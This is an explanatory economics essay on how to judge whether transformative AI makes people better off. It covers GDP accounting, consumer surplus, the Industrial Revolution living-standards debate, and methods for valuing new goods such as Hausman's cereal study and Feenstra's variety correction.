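# How to Tell Whether Transformative AI Has Made People Better Off

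## What does "better off" mean, and what does GDP count?

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the economy and daily life on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Welfare, in economics, means how well people's lives go for them. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces. *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability* (Harper, 2025), a presentation by the manager of the latest revision of the international rules for national accounts, describes GDP as a summary of economic activity and not a measure of well-being. People will probably still use it to judge whether AI has raised welfare, because it is familiar and governments publish it every quarter.

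Economic data do not yet show AI having effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper from the US central bank, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in mid-2026 that investment in data centres had risen sharply, while the effects on jobs and overall productivity still looked small. They think large and lasting productivity effects are likely, because AI spreads widely, sets off further inventions and keeps improving.

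People who argue about AI and living standards often merge three questions: whether people are better off than before, whether they are better off than they would have been without AI, and which people are better off. Suppose that living standards in some country rise by 20% over two decades of AI. Its people are better off than before, but if standards would have risen by 30% without AI, then AI has left them worse off than they would have been. Nobody can observe that 30%, because it describes what would have happened without AI (the counterfactual). A 20% rise in the average can also leave most people no better off. If ten people earn $50,000 each, and one goes up to $150,000 while the other nine stay where they were, average income rises by exactly 20%.

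### Three ideas of being better off

Most economists start from preferences and consider a person better off when they get more of what they would choose for themselves. This approach is appealing partly because economists can observe choices and use money as a common scale. They can compare a cheaper flight with a better phone, for example, by finding out what people would pay for each. The approach also lets people judge for themselves what is good for them. But people sometimes choose badly, out of ignorance or habit, so an app that keeps somebody scrolling until three in the morning can look beneficial by this standard even when it isn't.

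On another view, how well off people are depends only on how their lives feel to them. If AI leaves people happier, calmer or less lonely, it has made them better off, whatever they bought. An advantage of this view is that researchers can ask people directly how they feel. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the classic objection in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give anyone any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, so they seem to care about something besides their feelings.

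The remaining view is that things such as health, knowledge, friendship and the freedom to decide how to live make a life go well in themselves. It implies that a person who has grown used to poor health and no longer complains of it still lacks something, which seems right. But somebody has to list these things and decide how much each one counts, and people from different traditions will write different lists.

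Which view we hold hardly matters for a cancer cure, but it matters a good deal for something like an AI companion that a man comes to prefer to his old friends, because he has what he chose and may well feel better, but has lost his friendships.

### How GDP works

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up any one of three things: the value that each business adds (its output minus what it bought from other businesses), what final buyers spend, or the incomes that people earn from production. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, give an AI example for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles American GDP. A telephone company pays a software firm $100 for an AI customer-service program, and the software firm buys $20 of rent, electricity and other inputs. All three methods give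 $100: the software firm adds $80 of value and its suppliers add $20, the final buyer spends $100, and workers receive $60 while owners keep $40.

That figure is nominal GDP, which uses the prices people actually paid. It goes up when prices go up, even if nobody makes anything more. So statisticians build a price index (or deflator), a measure of average price change, and divide nominal GDP by it to get real GDP. Growth in real GDP is an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by spending:

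real growth = Σ sᵢ × gᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of total spending on good i, and gᵢ is the growth in its quantity. An economy with only two goods illustrates the formula.

| | Meals | Computing | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 at $9.00 | 100 hours at $1.00 | $1,000 |
| Year 2 | 102 at $9.00 | 150 hours at $0.60 | $1,008 |

At year 1 prices, meals take 90% of spending and computing takes 10%, so real growth is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. Computing is cheaper in year 2, so at that year's prices it would make up only 6.25% of the cost of the year 1 purchases, and real growth with those weights is 5.0%. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two results, 5.9%. Nominal spending grew by just 0.8%, so the price index fell by about 4.8%. Chain-weighting repeats this calculation for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiplies the results together, so the weights reflect changes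 in what people buy.

The weights are the reason real GDP tells us anything about welfare at all. Someone who buys one more hour of computing for $1 presumably values that hour at $1 or more, so for small changes prices are a fair guide to what extra goods are worth to people. The formula has no term for value above the price, though. And a free good has a spending share of zero, so the use of a free chatbot can grow a hundredfold and add nothing to growth. (Goods that did not exist in the earlier period make further trouble for chain-weighting.)

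GDP also leaves out most unpaid work at home. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, recall the economist Ha-Joon Chang's argument that the washing machine changed the world more than the internet did. GDP counts the machine when a shop sells it, but not the hours it frees. Household income and consumption would show some of this more clearly than total output does. IPSP (2026), a policy brief on measuring progress, points out that these measures track households' economic welfare closely, but that economists and journalists give them little attention compared with GDP per person. These measures still count only what has a price or an official estimate of one.

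### What buyers gain beyond the price

Suppose five people would pay at most $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10 a month for an AI assistant. These amounts form a demand curve, which shows how many people would buy at each price. At $20 a month, four people buy, paying $80 in total for something worth $140 to them. The $60 difference is their consumer surplus, the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Only the $80 is counted in GDP. If the price drops to zero, all five use the assistant and consumer surplus rises to $150, but their use adds nothing to GDP.

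A person's willingness to pay is the most they would give to get something, and their willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. The two amounts often differ. The person at the bottom of the list may offer only $10 because she has little money to spare, yet want $60 a month to go without the assistant once she relies on it, since her budget doesn't limit what she can ask for. Researchers who ask people what AI is worth to them can therefore get quite different answers depending on which amount they ask about. Coyle and Poquiz list experiments of this general kind among the ways to value free AI services.

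By these definitions, GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $120 a year for an online proofreading service that is worth $200 a year to them. GDP includes $120,000 of proofreading, and the customers have a surplus of $80,000. Then a free chatbot starts doing the job equally well. The $120,000 disappears from both nominal and real GDP, and the users' surplus rises to $200,000.

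The users have gained $120,000, but the proofreaders have lost the same amount in income. If the proofreaders never work again, the chatbot has mostly moved money from them to their former customers. If they find other jobs that pay $90,000 between them, GDP is down by only $30,000, and people as a whole are $90,000 better off, leaving aside the cost of running the chatbot and how the proofreaders feel about their new jobs. Even then, the proofreaders earn $30,000 less than before. The size of the overall gain therefore depends on what happens to the people AI displaces.

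Coyle and Poquiz expect cases like this in medicine and law, where a chatbot might sort patients accurately or speed up legal work while recorded output falls. They also say total output may eventually rise as the rest of the economy adjusts. The American economy as a whole does not currently look like the proofreading example. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put real growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the quarter before. Recorded output could still be falling in particular markets, since growth elsewhere can easily offset those losses.

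GDP can also rise when nobody gains. Suppose criminals start using AI to fake the voices of people's relatives on the phone, and a million households each pay $50 a year for a filter that blocks every such call. They work a few extra hours to afford it. GDP rises by $50 million because consumers have bought a new service, but the households otherwise consume what they did before and have slightly less free time. The criminals get nothing, and the people who make the filter earn what they would have earned in another job. The filter is worth buying once the calls exist, but GDP counts it without subtracting the harm from the threat that made it necessary.

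### Where AI appears in the accounts

When a household pays for a chatbot subscription, the payment enters GDP as consumption, but most users don't pay. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025, OpenAI's standard paid service had about 15.5 million subscribers out of some 400 million weekly users, or fewer than one in 25. These figures are now rather old.

When a firm pays for an AI tool, how GDP counts the purchase depends on how long the licence runs. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a software firm spends $25 on three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 is an input, so the AI company adds $25 of value, the software firm adds $75, and GDP is $100. If the tool saved the firm weeks of work, the benefit is part of its operating surplus, and statisticians cannot separate it from the rest. If the $25 had bought a two-year licence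 instead, the purchase would have counted as investment in an asset, and GDP would have been $125.

The most visible sign of AI is the building of data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put spending on them and their equipment at about 2.5% of US GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, however, he estimated that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending above its earlier trend came to 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count as American production. Furman stresses that this is one model, but Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found much the same pattern in the national accounts for 2025. They also calculated that sales of services from the new data centres could soon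 add to GDP on a scale comparable to the investment so far.

This spending is not yet evidence of whether people are better off. GDP counts the spending on a data centre during construction, before anyone uses it, and would count it the same way if no one ever did.

The rules for calculating GDP come from an international manual. Its newest edition, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition and adds guidance on digital products. A draft of the digital chapter, the United Nations' *Chapter 22*, classifies AI as a special type of software and encourages countries to report it as a separate item within computer software. Data also becomes an asset. When a firm gathers its own data, statisticians value it at what it cost to produce, which may be far from what it is worth. If a program improves through use, statisticians record no new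 investment and may assume that the program will last longer. Under these rules, a person who lets a free service collect their data has not produced or sold anything.

British GDP still follows the 2008 manual, which does not mention AI, according to *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, a September 2026 article from the UK's statistics office, the ONS. The US accounts have no line for AI either, Highfill and Samuels (2026) report in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In June, BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental figures on the size of the American AI economy within the year. PIIE (2026), a Washington think tank, has made a preliminary estimate of about $250 billion for 2025, in nominal terms. Such figures measure the size of an industry, but its customers may gain much more or much less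 than that.

A separate line for AI would still miss much of what happens inside firms. Much of AI's promise lies in its use as an input to other work, a role Coyle and Poquiz compare to the steam engine's. If anyone had kept tables of what each industry bought and sold during the Industrial Revolution, the tables would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system. To see that, someone would have had to count new factories and the textile workers living in towns.

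Coyle and Poquiz give the modern example of a newspaper that lets AI write its routine stories. It employs fewer reporters, and those who remain spend their time editing and checking facts, but their official occupation category hasn't changed. Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to collect more data on the tasks people do and how they use their time. They argue that time-use data could help show welfare gains that the usual statistics miss. Real GDP eventually includes extra cotton, but it doesn't measure what people's working days are like. A journalist who used to write and now corrects AI copy may be much better or worse off with no change in pay.

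## What happened when historians asked this about the Industrial Revolution?

The closest precedent for judging transformative AI is the argument over whether industrialisation made English workers better off between about 1770 and 1870. It began while England was still industrialising. In 1845, Friedrich Engels complained that factory owners were getting rich on the misery of their workers. Historians have argued about it ever since, and Floud's *A Tall Story* quotes a description of the dispute as the "longest-running controversy in British economic history".

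Historians disagreed partly because of politics. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* describes the debate as a clash between critics and defenders of capitalism that intensified during the Cold War. But historians with no political stake in the answer would probably have disagreed too, because the records are sparse and different measures of living standards moved in different directions. Those who think workers gained a lot before 1850 are called optimists, and those who think workers gained little or nothing are called pessimists.

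### Wages and the cost of living

Historians measure what wages could buy by dividing them by a price index for the things workers bought. Charles Feinstein did this for British manual workers in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), then adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark used building workers' wages and a new price index in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (2005), and found much faster growth. Clark's later paper, *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008* (2010), estimated that real wages grew faster than output per person, with unskilled workers gaining most.

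Most of this disagreement is about prices. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, traces Clark's new conclusions about wages to his price index. The choice of goods in the index's basket can matter a lot. For example, a family's wages might rise by 20% while bread becomes 10% more expensive and cotton cloth halves in price. If bread is 90% of the basket and cloth 10%, prices have risen by 4% and the real wage by 15%. If bread is 70% and cloth 30%, prices have fallen by 8% and the real wage has risen by 30%. Poor families spent most of their money on food, so a basket with a lot of manufactured goods will make them look better off than they were.

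Historians also have to choose between price records for the same item. Clark takes house rents from charities' records of new lettings, while Feinstein takes them from the assessed value of all property. Allen found that the two series rise by almost the same amount between 1770 and 1860, but Clark's rises earlier, because landlords can charge new tenants more as soon as prices go up. If the comparison starts in 1801, rents therefore rise less on Clark's figures, which makes real wages appear to grow more.

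In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen went through both indices piece by piece and built a new one from what he thought were the best parts of each. His index was much closer to Feinstein's. This seriously weakens Clark's position, although Allen had taken a side in the debate and chose the parts himself. All these indices may also miss some of the gain from better goods, such as brighter lamps.

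Joel Mokyr tried to avoid the price problem. In *Is There Still Life in the Pessimist Case* (1988), he estimated how living standards were related to the consumption of a few key commodities between 1855 and 1900, then used that relation to estimate living standards back to 1790. His results suggested that workers gained little or nothing before 1850. The method works only if the relation was the same in both periods, but changes in taste or in taxes on those goods could have altered it.

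### Engels' pause

Allen combined Feinstein's wages with the standard estimates of British output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He named the first phase "Engels' pause". His annual growth rates place the worst of it after 1800:

| | Output per worker (% a year) | Real wage (% a year) |
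|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

The dates are approximate. The output estimates exist for only five years between 1760 and 1860, and Allen filled in the years between them.

The extra output that workers didn't get seems to have gone to the owners of capital. By Allen's estimates, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, while profits' share rose from 20% to over 40%. The rate of return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

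Allen explains the pause in wages with a model of the whole economy. New technology such as mechanical spinning and steam power increased the demand for capital, including factories, machines, houses and roads. Extra workers were a poor substitute for capital, so the owners of capital could take a larger share of income. They invested part of their profits, but the stock of capital took decades to catch up with the technology. Once it had, around 1850, wages rose along with output. Rapid population growth made the pause longer, because each new worker needed equipment too. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared. But population growth can't be the whole explanation, since it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly.

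Allen still found a pause when he repeated the exercise with Clark's wage figures, which use Clark's price estimates, though the shift of income away from workers was smaller. Clark's conclusion that workers were the main winners also depends on output having grown more slowly than most historians think. So there probably was a pause, but its size is much less certain.

Crafts (2023), in *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but argues that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true because the prices of what workers make and the prices of what they buy can move differently. For example, a weaver might make 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 10 shillings, and earn half of that, 5 shillings. If a machine doubles his output to 20 yards but the price of cloth halves, the cloth still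 sells for 10 shillings and his half is still 5. If the price of bread hasn't changed, he can't buy any more of it than before.

On this account, workers' living standards lagged because the things they bought were expensive compared with the things they made, not because employers kept more of the proceeds. Allen answers that labour's share also fell when measured in the prices of the time, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. Relative prices can't explain that fall, but it is much smaller than the one his main figures imply.

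### Hours, health and dirty towns

Real wages don't account for how long people worked to earn them. In *The Longest Years* (2001), Hans-Joachim Voth used testimony from many witnesses in criminal trials, who often mentioned what they had been doing at a particular time on a particular day, to estimate when people started and stopped work and which days they took off. He found a large increase in working time. Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, estimated that working time rose from roughly 2,500 hours a year in 1760 to 3,200 in 1850, equivalent to going from about 48 to 62 hours a week with no holidays.

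If a worker's annual pay buys 12% more but takes 28% more hours to earn, each hour's pay buys about an eighth less. Longer hours also inflate the output figures. Allen did not adjust for them, and says that some of the productivity growth he reports may be due to people working harder.

Then there is health. Slides from a Bank of England event on technology and work give these estimates of life expectancy at birth, in years:

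| | 1811–20 | 1861–70 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

Life expectancy rose in every kind of place, but the national average hardly changed because people were moving from the countryside to towns, where they died younger. Manchester grew from 75,000 inhabitants in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. Somebody looking only at the national average would think health hadn't changed in fifty years, but the separate figures for each kind of place don't show that millions of people now lived where life was about ten years shorter.

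Historians disagree about whether life expectancy in industrial cities collapsed in the 1830s and 1840s. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued in 1998 that it did. Romola Davenport, in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends* (2021), replied that there is no robust evidence of a major fall. She does find that more young children died, but this happened in the countryside as well as in towns and continued until the 1860s. She attributes much of it to scarlet fever becoming more deadly. If she is right, part of the damage that pessimists blame on industrialisation would have happened without it.

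Adult height is another measure of health, because children who eat badly, fall ill often or do heavy work grow less. It is useful for periods with poor wage records, since armies measured their recruits. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory, in *Height, Health and History* (1990), found that the average height of British men rose among those born up to the early nineteenth century and was lower among those born in the following decades. John Komlos used similar records and found that heights were already falling in the late eighteenth century.

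Recruits' heights are hard to interpret because most recruits were volunteers. When civilian jobs improve, tall and healthy men have less reason to join the army, so the average recruit can get shorter even if the population does not. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz made this objection in 2017, and it applies to much of the evidence on height. Heights give the pessimists some support, but I wouldn't be surprised if part of the fall reflected a change in who enlisted.

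In a 1981 article, Jeffrey Williamson tried to estimate how much extra pay workers needed to accept bad conditions in towns. If workers can move freely and know what conditions to expect, employers in an unpleasant town have to pay more to attract them. For example, if a job pays 10 shillings a week in a clean town and 11 in a filthy one, the extra shilling is what workers need to put up with the filth. Williamson compared towns' wages with their infant mortality, crowding and size, and concluded that bad conditions cancelled only a small part of the rise in real wages.

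This method is ingenious, but it probably understates the harm. The extra shilling was enough to attract the workers who were most willing to move, and many of them may not have known how dangerous the towns were. People who had grown up there and couldn't afford to leave may have needed far more to make up for the danger. Many of those who died were young children, who hadn't chosen to live there and didn't earn the higher wage.

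### Adding the measures together

Because wages, hours and health moved in different directions, some historians have tried to combine them into a single measure. *Optimism or pessimism* (Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong, 2021) combines real wages, life expectancy, working time and income inequality into an index for 1760 to 1850. Its method, which the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow developed to compare countries, weights each item by an estimate of how much it matters to a typical person.

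The historians found that welfare fell by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800. Life expectancy rose by five years, which made up for falling real wages but not for longer working hours and greater inequality as well. After 1800, hours and inequality levelled off, wages rose, and welfare grew by almost 0.7% a year even though health had stopped improving. By 1850 welfare was 22% higher than in 1760, an average rise of about 0.2% a year. GDP per person grew somewhat more over the whole period, and it rose slightly before 1800, while welfare was falling. Over the ninety years, better health added more to welfare than higher wages did.

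Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong say these results do not support an optimistic reading, but a commentary from AIER, an American free-market think tank, treats them as good news about industrialisation. It points out that between 1800 and 1850 the index rose by 39% and GDP per person by only 32%. Both sets of figures are right, but AIER's comparison starts at the low point, after four decades of decline, so it covers only the recovery.

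The index also depends on the wage figures that historians were already disputing. In its figures, real wages fall by almost 0.3% a year before 1800, whereas in Allen's they rise by 0.39%. Over forty years that difference comes to about 30%, more than the index's entire gain by 1850. With Allen's wages, the index's decline before 1800 might well disappear. Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong also leave out education, pollution and factory working conditions.

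### How far the precedent applies to AI

Whichever wage series is right, the English case shows that output and workers' living standards can grow at very different rates for a generation or more. Output per worker had risen steadily by 1840, but a labourer might have seen hardly any improvement in his own life over his working years.

Averages also hid people who did much worse. Handloom weavers lost most of their income as power looms spread. Small families with both parents often did fairly well, while large families and those that had lost a parent relied on child labour and poor relief. Life expectancy at birth in large towns was 32.5 years in the 1810s, so many children born there died before wages began to rise quickly. Later growth made the descendants of these workers far richer, but it did not help those who died before it came.

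One good reason not to expect AI to repeat this history is that the technology of the Industrial Revolution spread slowly. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, cites Crafts's estimates that productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. From 1770 to 1820, wages rose by 12% and GDP per worker by 16%, so on these figures there was little growth for workers to miss out on. If AI raises output much faster, there will be more to share, but people may also have less time to adjust.

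England's population was also growing unusually fast. Crafts and Mills, in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimate that the population could grow by up to 0.4% a year without lowering real wages before 1760, and by up to 1.5% afterwards. In their simulations, the same surge in population would have had a catastrophic effect on wages before the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slow wage growth may therefore have been a good outcome. Workers in 1830 could have been hardly better off than their grandparents and still much better off than they would have been without the new technology. Most rich countries face no such surge today, so stagnant wages under AI would be harder to excuse.

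Crafts also rejects the idea that machines took income from labour during the Industrial Revolution. In an earlier version of his paper on wages (2020), he wrote that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". Much of the harm to health came from crowding people into towns without clean water or sewers, which the spread of AI does not require.

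But the precedent could also be too comforting. In Allen's account, the pause ended because machines still needed workers, so building more machines eventually made workers more valuable. If AI can do most of the work people do, building more of it may not raise wages in the same way, and a pause could last much longer than it did in England.

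## How can a good that did not exist before be valued?

A price index compares the prices of the same goods in two periods, but a new good has no price in the first. Economists call this the new-goods problem. Historians can follow the price of bread from 1770 to 1870 because people bought bread throughout, but they can't do the same for a railway journey, which nobody could buy in 1770.

Leaving a new good out of a price index gives the wrong answer even in a simple case. Suppose a household spends $100 a week on familiar goods. The next year it spends $95 on those goods and $5 on an AI assistant that has just gone on sale, and no other price has changed. A price index built from the familiar goods does not change, so the household's real spending appears unchanged too. But the household could have kept buying what it bought before and chose to give up $5 of it for the assistant, so it is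 presumably better off, though it is hard to say by how much.

### The reservation price

Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, trace the standard answer to John Hicks. In 1940 he proposed that, for the period before a good existed, economists use the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it, now known as its reservation price. People are in the same position whether a good is not on sale or is too expensive for anyone to buy, so economists can treat the arrival of a new good as a fall in its price from the reservation price to the actual selling price.

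On a graph with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal axis, the demand curve meets the price axis at the reservation price. The consumer surplus from the new good is the area under the curve and above the price people pay. Calculating it exactly requires the whole curve, but Jerry Hausman's *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index* (2003) proposes an estimate that requires only one point on the curve and the slope there. It replaces the curve with a straight line that has the same slope at today's price.

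The slope comes from the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. Call it ε. Along the straight line, sales reach zero once the price p has risen by p/ε. The surplus is a triangle with that height and with a base equal to the quantity sold, q, so its area is ½ × (p/ε) × q. Since p × q is spending,

consumer surplus = spending / (2ε)

Suppose an AI tutor costs $20 a month and has a million subscribers. If its elasticity is 2, a 10% price rise would lose 20% of them. At that rate a 50% rise would lose them all, so the reservation price is $30. The surplus triangle is half of $10 times a million, or $5 million a month, which is a quarter of the $20 million that subscribers spend. If the elasticity were 5, the surplus would be only $2 million a month.

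Hausman regards this straight-line estimate as a lower bound, because most demand curves bow inwards. As the price rises, the least interested subscribers leave first, and those who remain are less sensitive to further increases. A few might pay $100, and the straight line leaves out what the tutor is worth to them above $30.

The estimate can be too high, though, when a close rival exists. If an equally good tutor costs $21, nobody will pay more than $21 for this one, and the true surplus is just under $1 million. Hausman acknowledges this exception but thinks it is unlikely for most new products, because buyers care about brands. It may be more common among AI services, where several companies sell similar assistants.

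The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the demand curve. Diewert and Feenstra compare the straight line with a curve that has the same elasticity at every price. That curve never touches the price axis, so the reservation price is infinite, but as long as the elasticity is above 1, the area under the curve is finite and equals spending / (ε − 1). For the tutor this comes to $20 million a month, four times the first estimate. Both calculations use the same price, sales and slope, and differ only in the demand assumed at prices that nobody has ever charged.

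### What was a new breakfast cereal worth?

The best-known attempt to estimate a reservation price, *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman 1996), studied Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. It was a good test because General Mills already sold two other kinds of Cheerios, so one might expect a third to be worth almost nothing.

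Hausman had supermarket checkout data from seven American cities for 137 weeks. He estimated how much cereal people bought overall, how they divided it between adult, children's and family cereals, and how they chose between brands within each group. To measure how buyers respond to price, he needed price changes that were not caused by changes in demand. He identified these using the same brand's prices in other cities. If a brand's price rose in Boston and Chicago together, he reasoned, the manufacturer's costs had probably risen.

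He estimated an elasticity of about 2.2 and a reservation price of $7.14 a pound, roughly twice the average price of $3.48. The 95% confidence interval for the reservation price was wide, extending down to $4.75. Consumer surplus came to $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per American. Prices in the data varied by about 50%, so no shop in the data had charged anything close to $7.14.

Hausman then extended the result to all cereals. Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of consumption, and if each had a reservation price of twice its actual price, the official price index for cereal would be about 25% too high. This step is much weaker than the first. About half of the 190 brands launched between 1980 and 1992 had already disappeared, so a successful brand may not be typical. The calculation also values every box at the full gap between the two prices, as though all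 the buyers would have paid $7.14. Measuring the buyers' gain as a triangle under the demand curve would halve it, bringing the figure down to about 12%.

One of two objections the economist Timothy Bresnahan made in a comment published with Hausman's chapter was about advertising. A national campaign makes people want a cereal more in every city at once, so shops everywhere can charge more for it and still sell plenty. Hausman's method would count the higher prices as a rise in costs, and buyers would seem less sensitive to price than they are. The estimated elasticity would then be too low and the surplus too high. If the true elasticity were 4.4, for example, the triangle would be half as big. Hausman had no advertising data to rule this out.

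Bresnahan's other objection was about how companies set prices. Hausman had calculated that the new brand let General Mills charge slightly more for its other Cheerios, because some customers put off by the higher prices would switch to the new brand. This reduced the gain to $66.8 million. But Hausman had assumed that rivals such as Kellogg would keep their prices the same. Bresnahan pointed out that rivals usually cut prices when a new competitor arrives, and that General Mills might not have raised its own prices either. If Bresnahan is right, the gain could be larger than Hausman thought.

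Hausman (2002), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the CPI*, replied that companies wouldn't keep launching products that consumers barely value. A launch usually costs between $30 million and $100 million. A company can recover that only by charging well above its production costs without losing most of its customers, and under those conditions customers get a sizeable surplus too. With a straight demand curve, the surplus is half of the company's profit before launch costs. A company that spends $60 million on a launch and expects to break even must therefore expect consumers to gain at least $30 million.

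This is a good argument that new brands are worth something, but it doesn't answer the point about advertising. It also supports a much smaller number, $30 million over the whole life of a brand rather than $78 million every year. And Hausman concedes that much of the company's profit may come from taking customers from rivals, so society as a whole need not gain. In *Measurement of Consumer Welfare*, a lecture on these methods, Nevo (2012) reported that most economists find Hausman's cereal figures too high, though he left open whether they are.

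### Fifteen years without the mobile phone

Mobile phones are a better guide to what might happen with AI, because they changed how people lived. They went on sale in the United States in 1983, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the US consumer price index (CPI), did not include them in the index until February 1998. By then, more than 55 million Americans had one, according to Hausman's *New Products and Price Indices*. Adding them did not change the CPI that month, because the BLS compared the price of mobile service with its price a month earlier and found no difference.

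When statisticians add a new good to a price index late, the index misses its earlier price changes. Suppose an AI service costs $100 a month at launch, $20 three years later, when statisticians add it to the index, and $15 the following year. The index will include only the 25% fall from $20 to $15, although the price has fallen by 85% since launch. It will also leave out the gain from being able to buy the service at all, which it would miss even if statisticians added the service on the first day.

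Hausman estimated that by waiting until 1998 to include mobile phones in its price index, the BLS missed about half of the fall in the price of mobile service, and that it would have missed only a quarter if it had started in 1988. In the official index, telecommunications prices rose by about 1.1% a year between 1988 and 1997. With mobile phones included, he found they fell by about 0.8% a year.

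His estimates of what phones were worth to their users are less settled. In the late 1990s he put the gain at more than $25 billion a year, but his 2003 article gives more than $50 billion for 1994 and $111 billion for 1999. NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward* reports that subscribers spent about $24 billion on mobile service in 1996. By the triangle formula, a surplus about equal to that spending implies an elasticity of roughly 0.5, meaning that a 10% price rise would reduce sales by only 5%. A demand curve with that elasticity at every price would make the surplus infinite. So the gain was clearly large, but its estimated size depends heavily on the demand curve the economist chooses.

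### Correcting for variety

Estimating a separate demand curve for every new product would be a huge job for a statistical agency. *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices* (Feenstra, 1994) introduced a correction that handles many new and disappearing goods together, and applied it to six kinds of manufactured US imports. The correction needs only spending shares and one number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily people switch between goods. If σ is 3 and one good becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people buy about 3% more of it relative to the other.

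The method assumes that σ is the same for every pair of goods. Under that assumption, the share of spending that goes to the continuing goods (those on sale in both periods) reveals how much people gain from having the others as well. If P is the cost of living with all the goods available, and P꜀ is what it would be with only the continuing ones, that share equals (P/P꜀) raised to the power σ − 1. Turning this around gives the correction, by which economists multiply the ordinary price index for continuing goods:

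(share of continuing goods now / share before)^(1/(σ − 1))

The household with the AI assistant spent 100% of its budget on continuing goods in the first year and 95% in the second. If σ is 3, the correction is the square root of 0.95, or about 0.975, so its cost of living has fallen by 2.5%. If σ is 7, the correction is the sixth root of 0.95, and the fall is 0.85%. People gain less from a new good that is a close substitute for old ones. Goods that disappear count as a loss. If the household had also spent 5% of its first-year budget on something that then went off the market, the two shares would be equal and the correction would be 1.

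The triangle formula gives smaller gains for the same household:

| Elasticity | Gain by the triangle formula | Fall in cost of living by Feenstra's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.83% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 0.36% | 0.85% |

Feenstra's correction assumes a demand curve that never reaches the price axis, which means that no price is high enough to stop shoppers from buying the good. Diewert and Feenstra tested how much this matters with sales of 19 varieties of frozen orange juice at a shop near Chicago. When two new varieties arrived, shoppers gained 0.83% by Feenstra's method, but only 0.13% by a more flexible model in which demand falls to zero at some finite price. Most of this sixfold difference arose because shoppers' estimated sensitivity to price was higher in the flexible model, which cut the gain to about a third. The shape of the demand curves accounted for the remaining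 factor of two. They still think Feenstra's method is the practical one for statistical agencies, because the flexible model is much harder to estimate.

Treating all goods as equally different causes a further problem, which an old example in Nevo's lecture illustrates. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company paints half of its buses blue. Nobody is better off, but if an economist counts the blue bus as a new good, and commuters spend the same on driving as on buses, continuing goods fall from 100% to 75% of spending. With σ at 3, Feenstra's correction would give a 13% fall in the cost of commuting. The economist can avoid this by counting all the buses as one good, but only after noticing that they are the same. A dozen AI apps that all run on the same model could lead to the same mistake.

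### Goods with no close predecessor

These methods work best for minor goods, such as a new cereal. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, begin with electric trams, cars, jet aircraft and telephones, which they credit with making an hour of human life far more valuable. For inventions this important, most of the surplus lies at prices far above any that people have paid.

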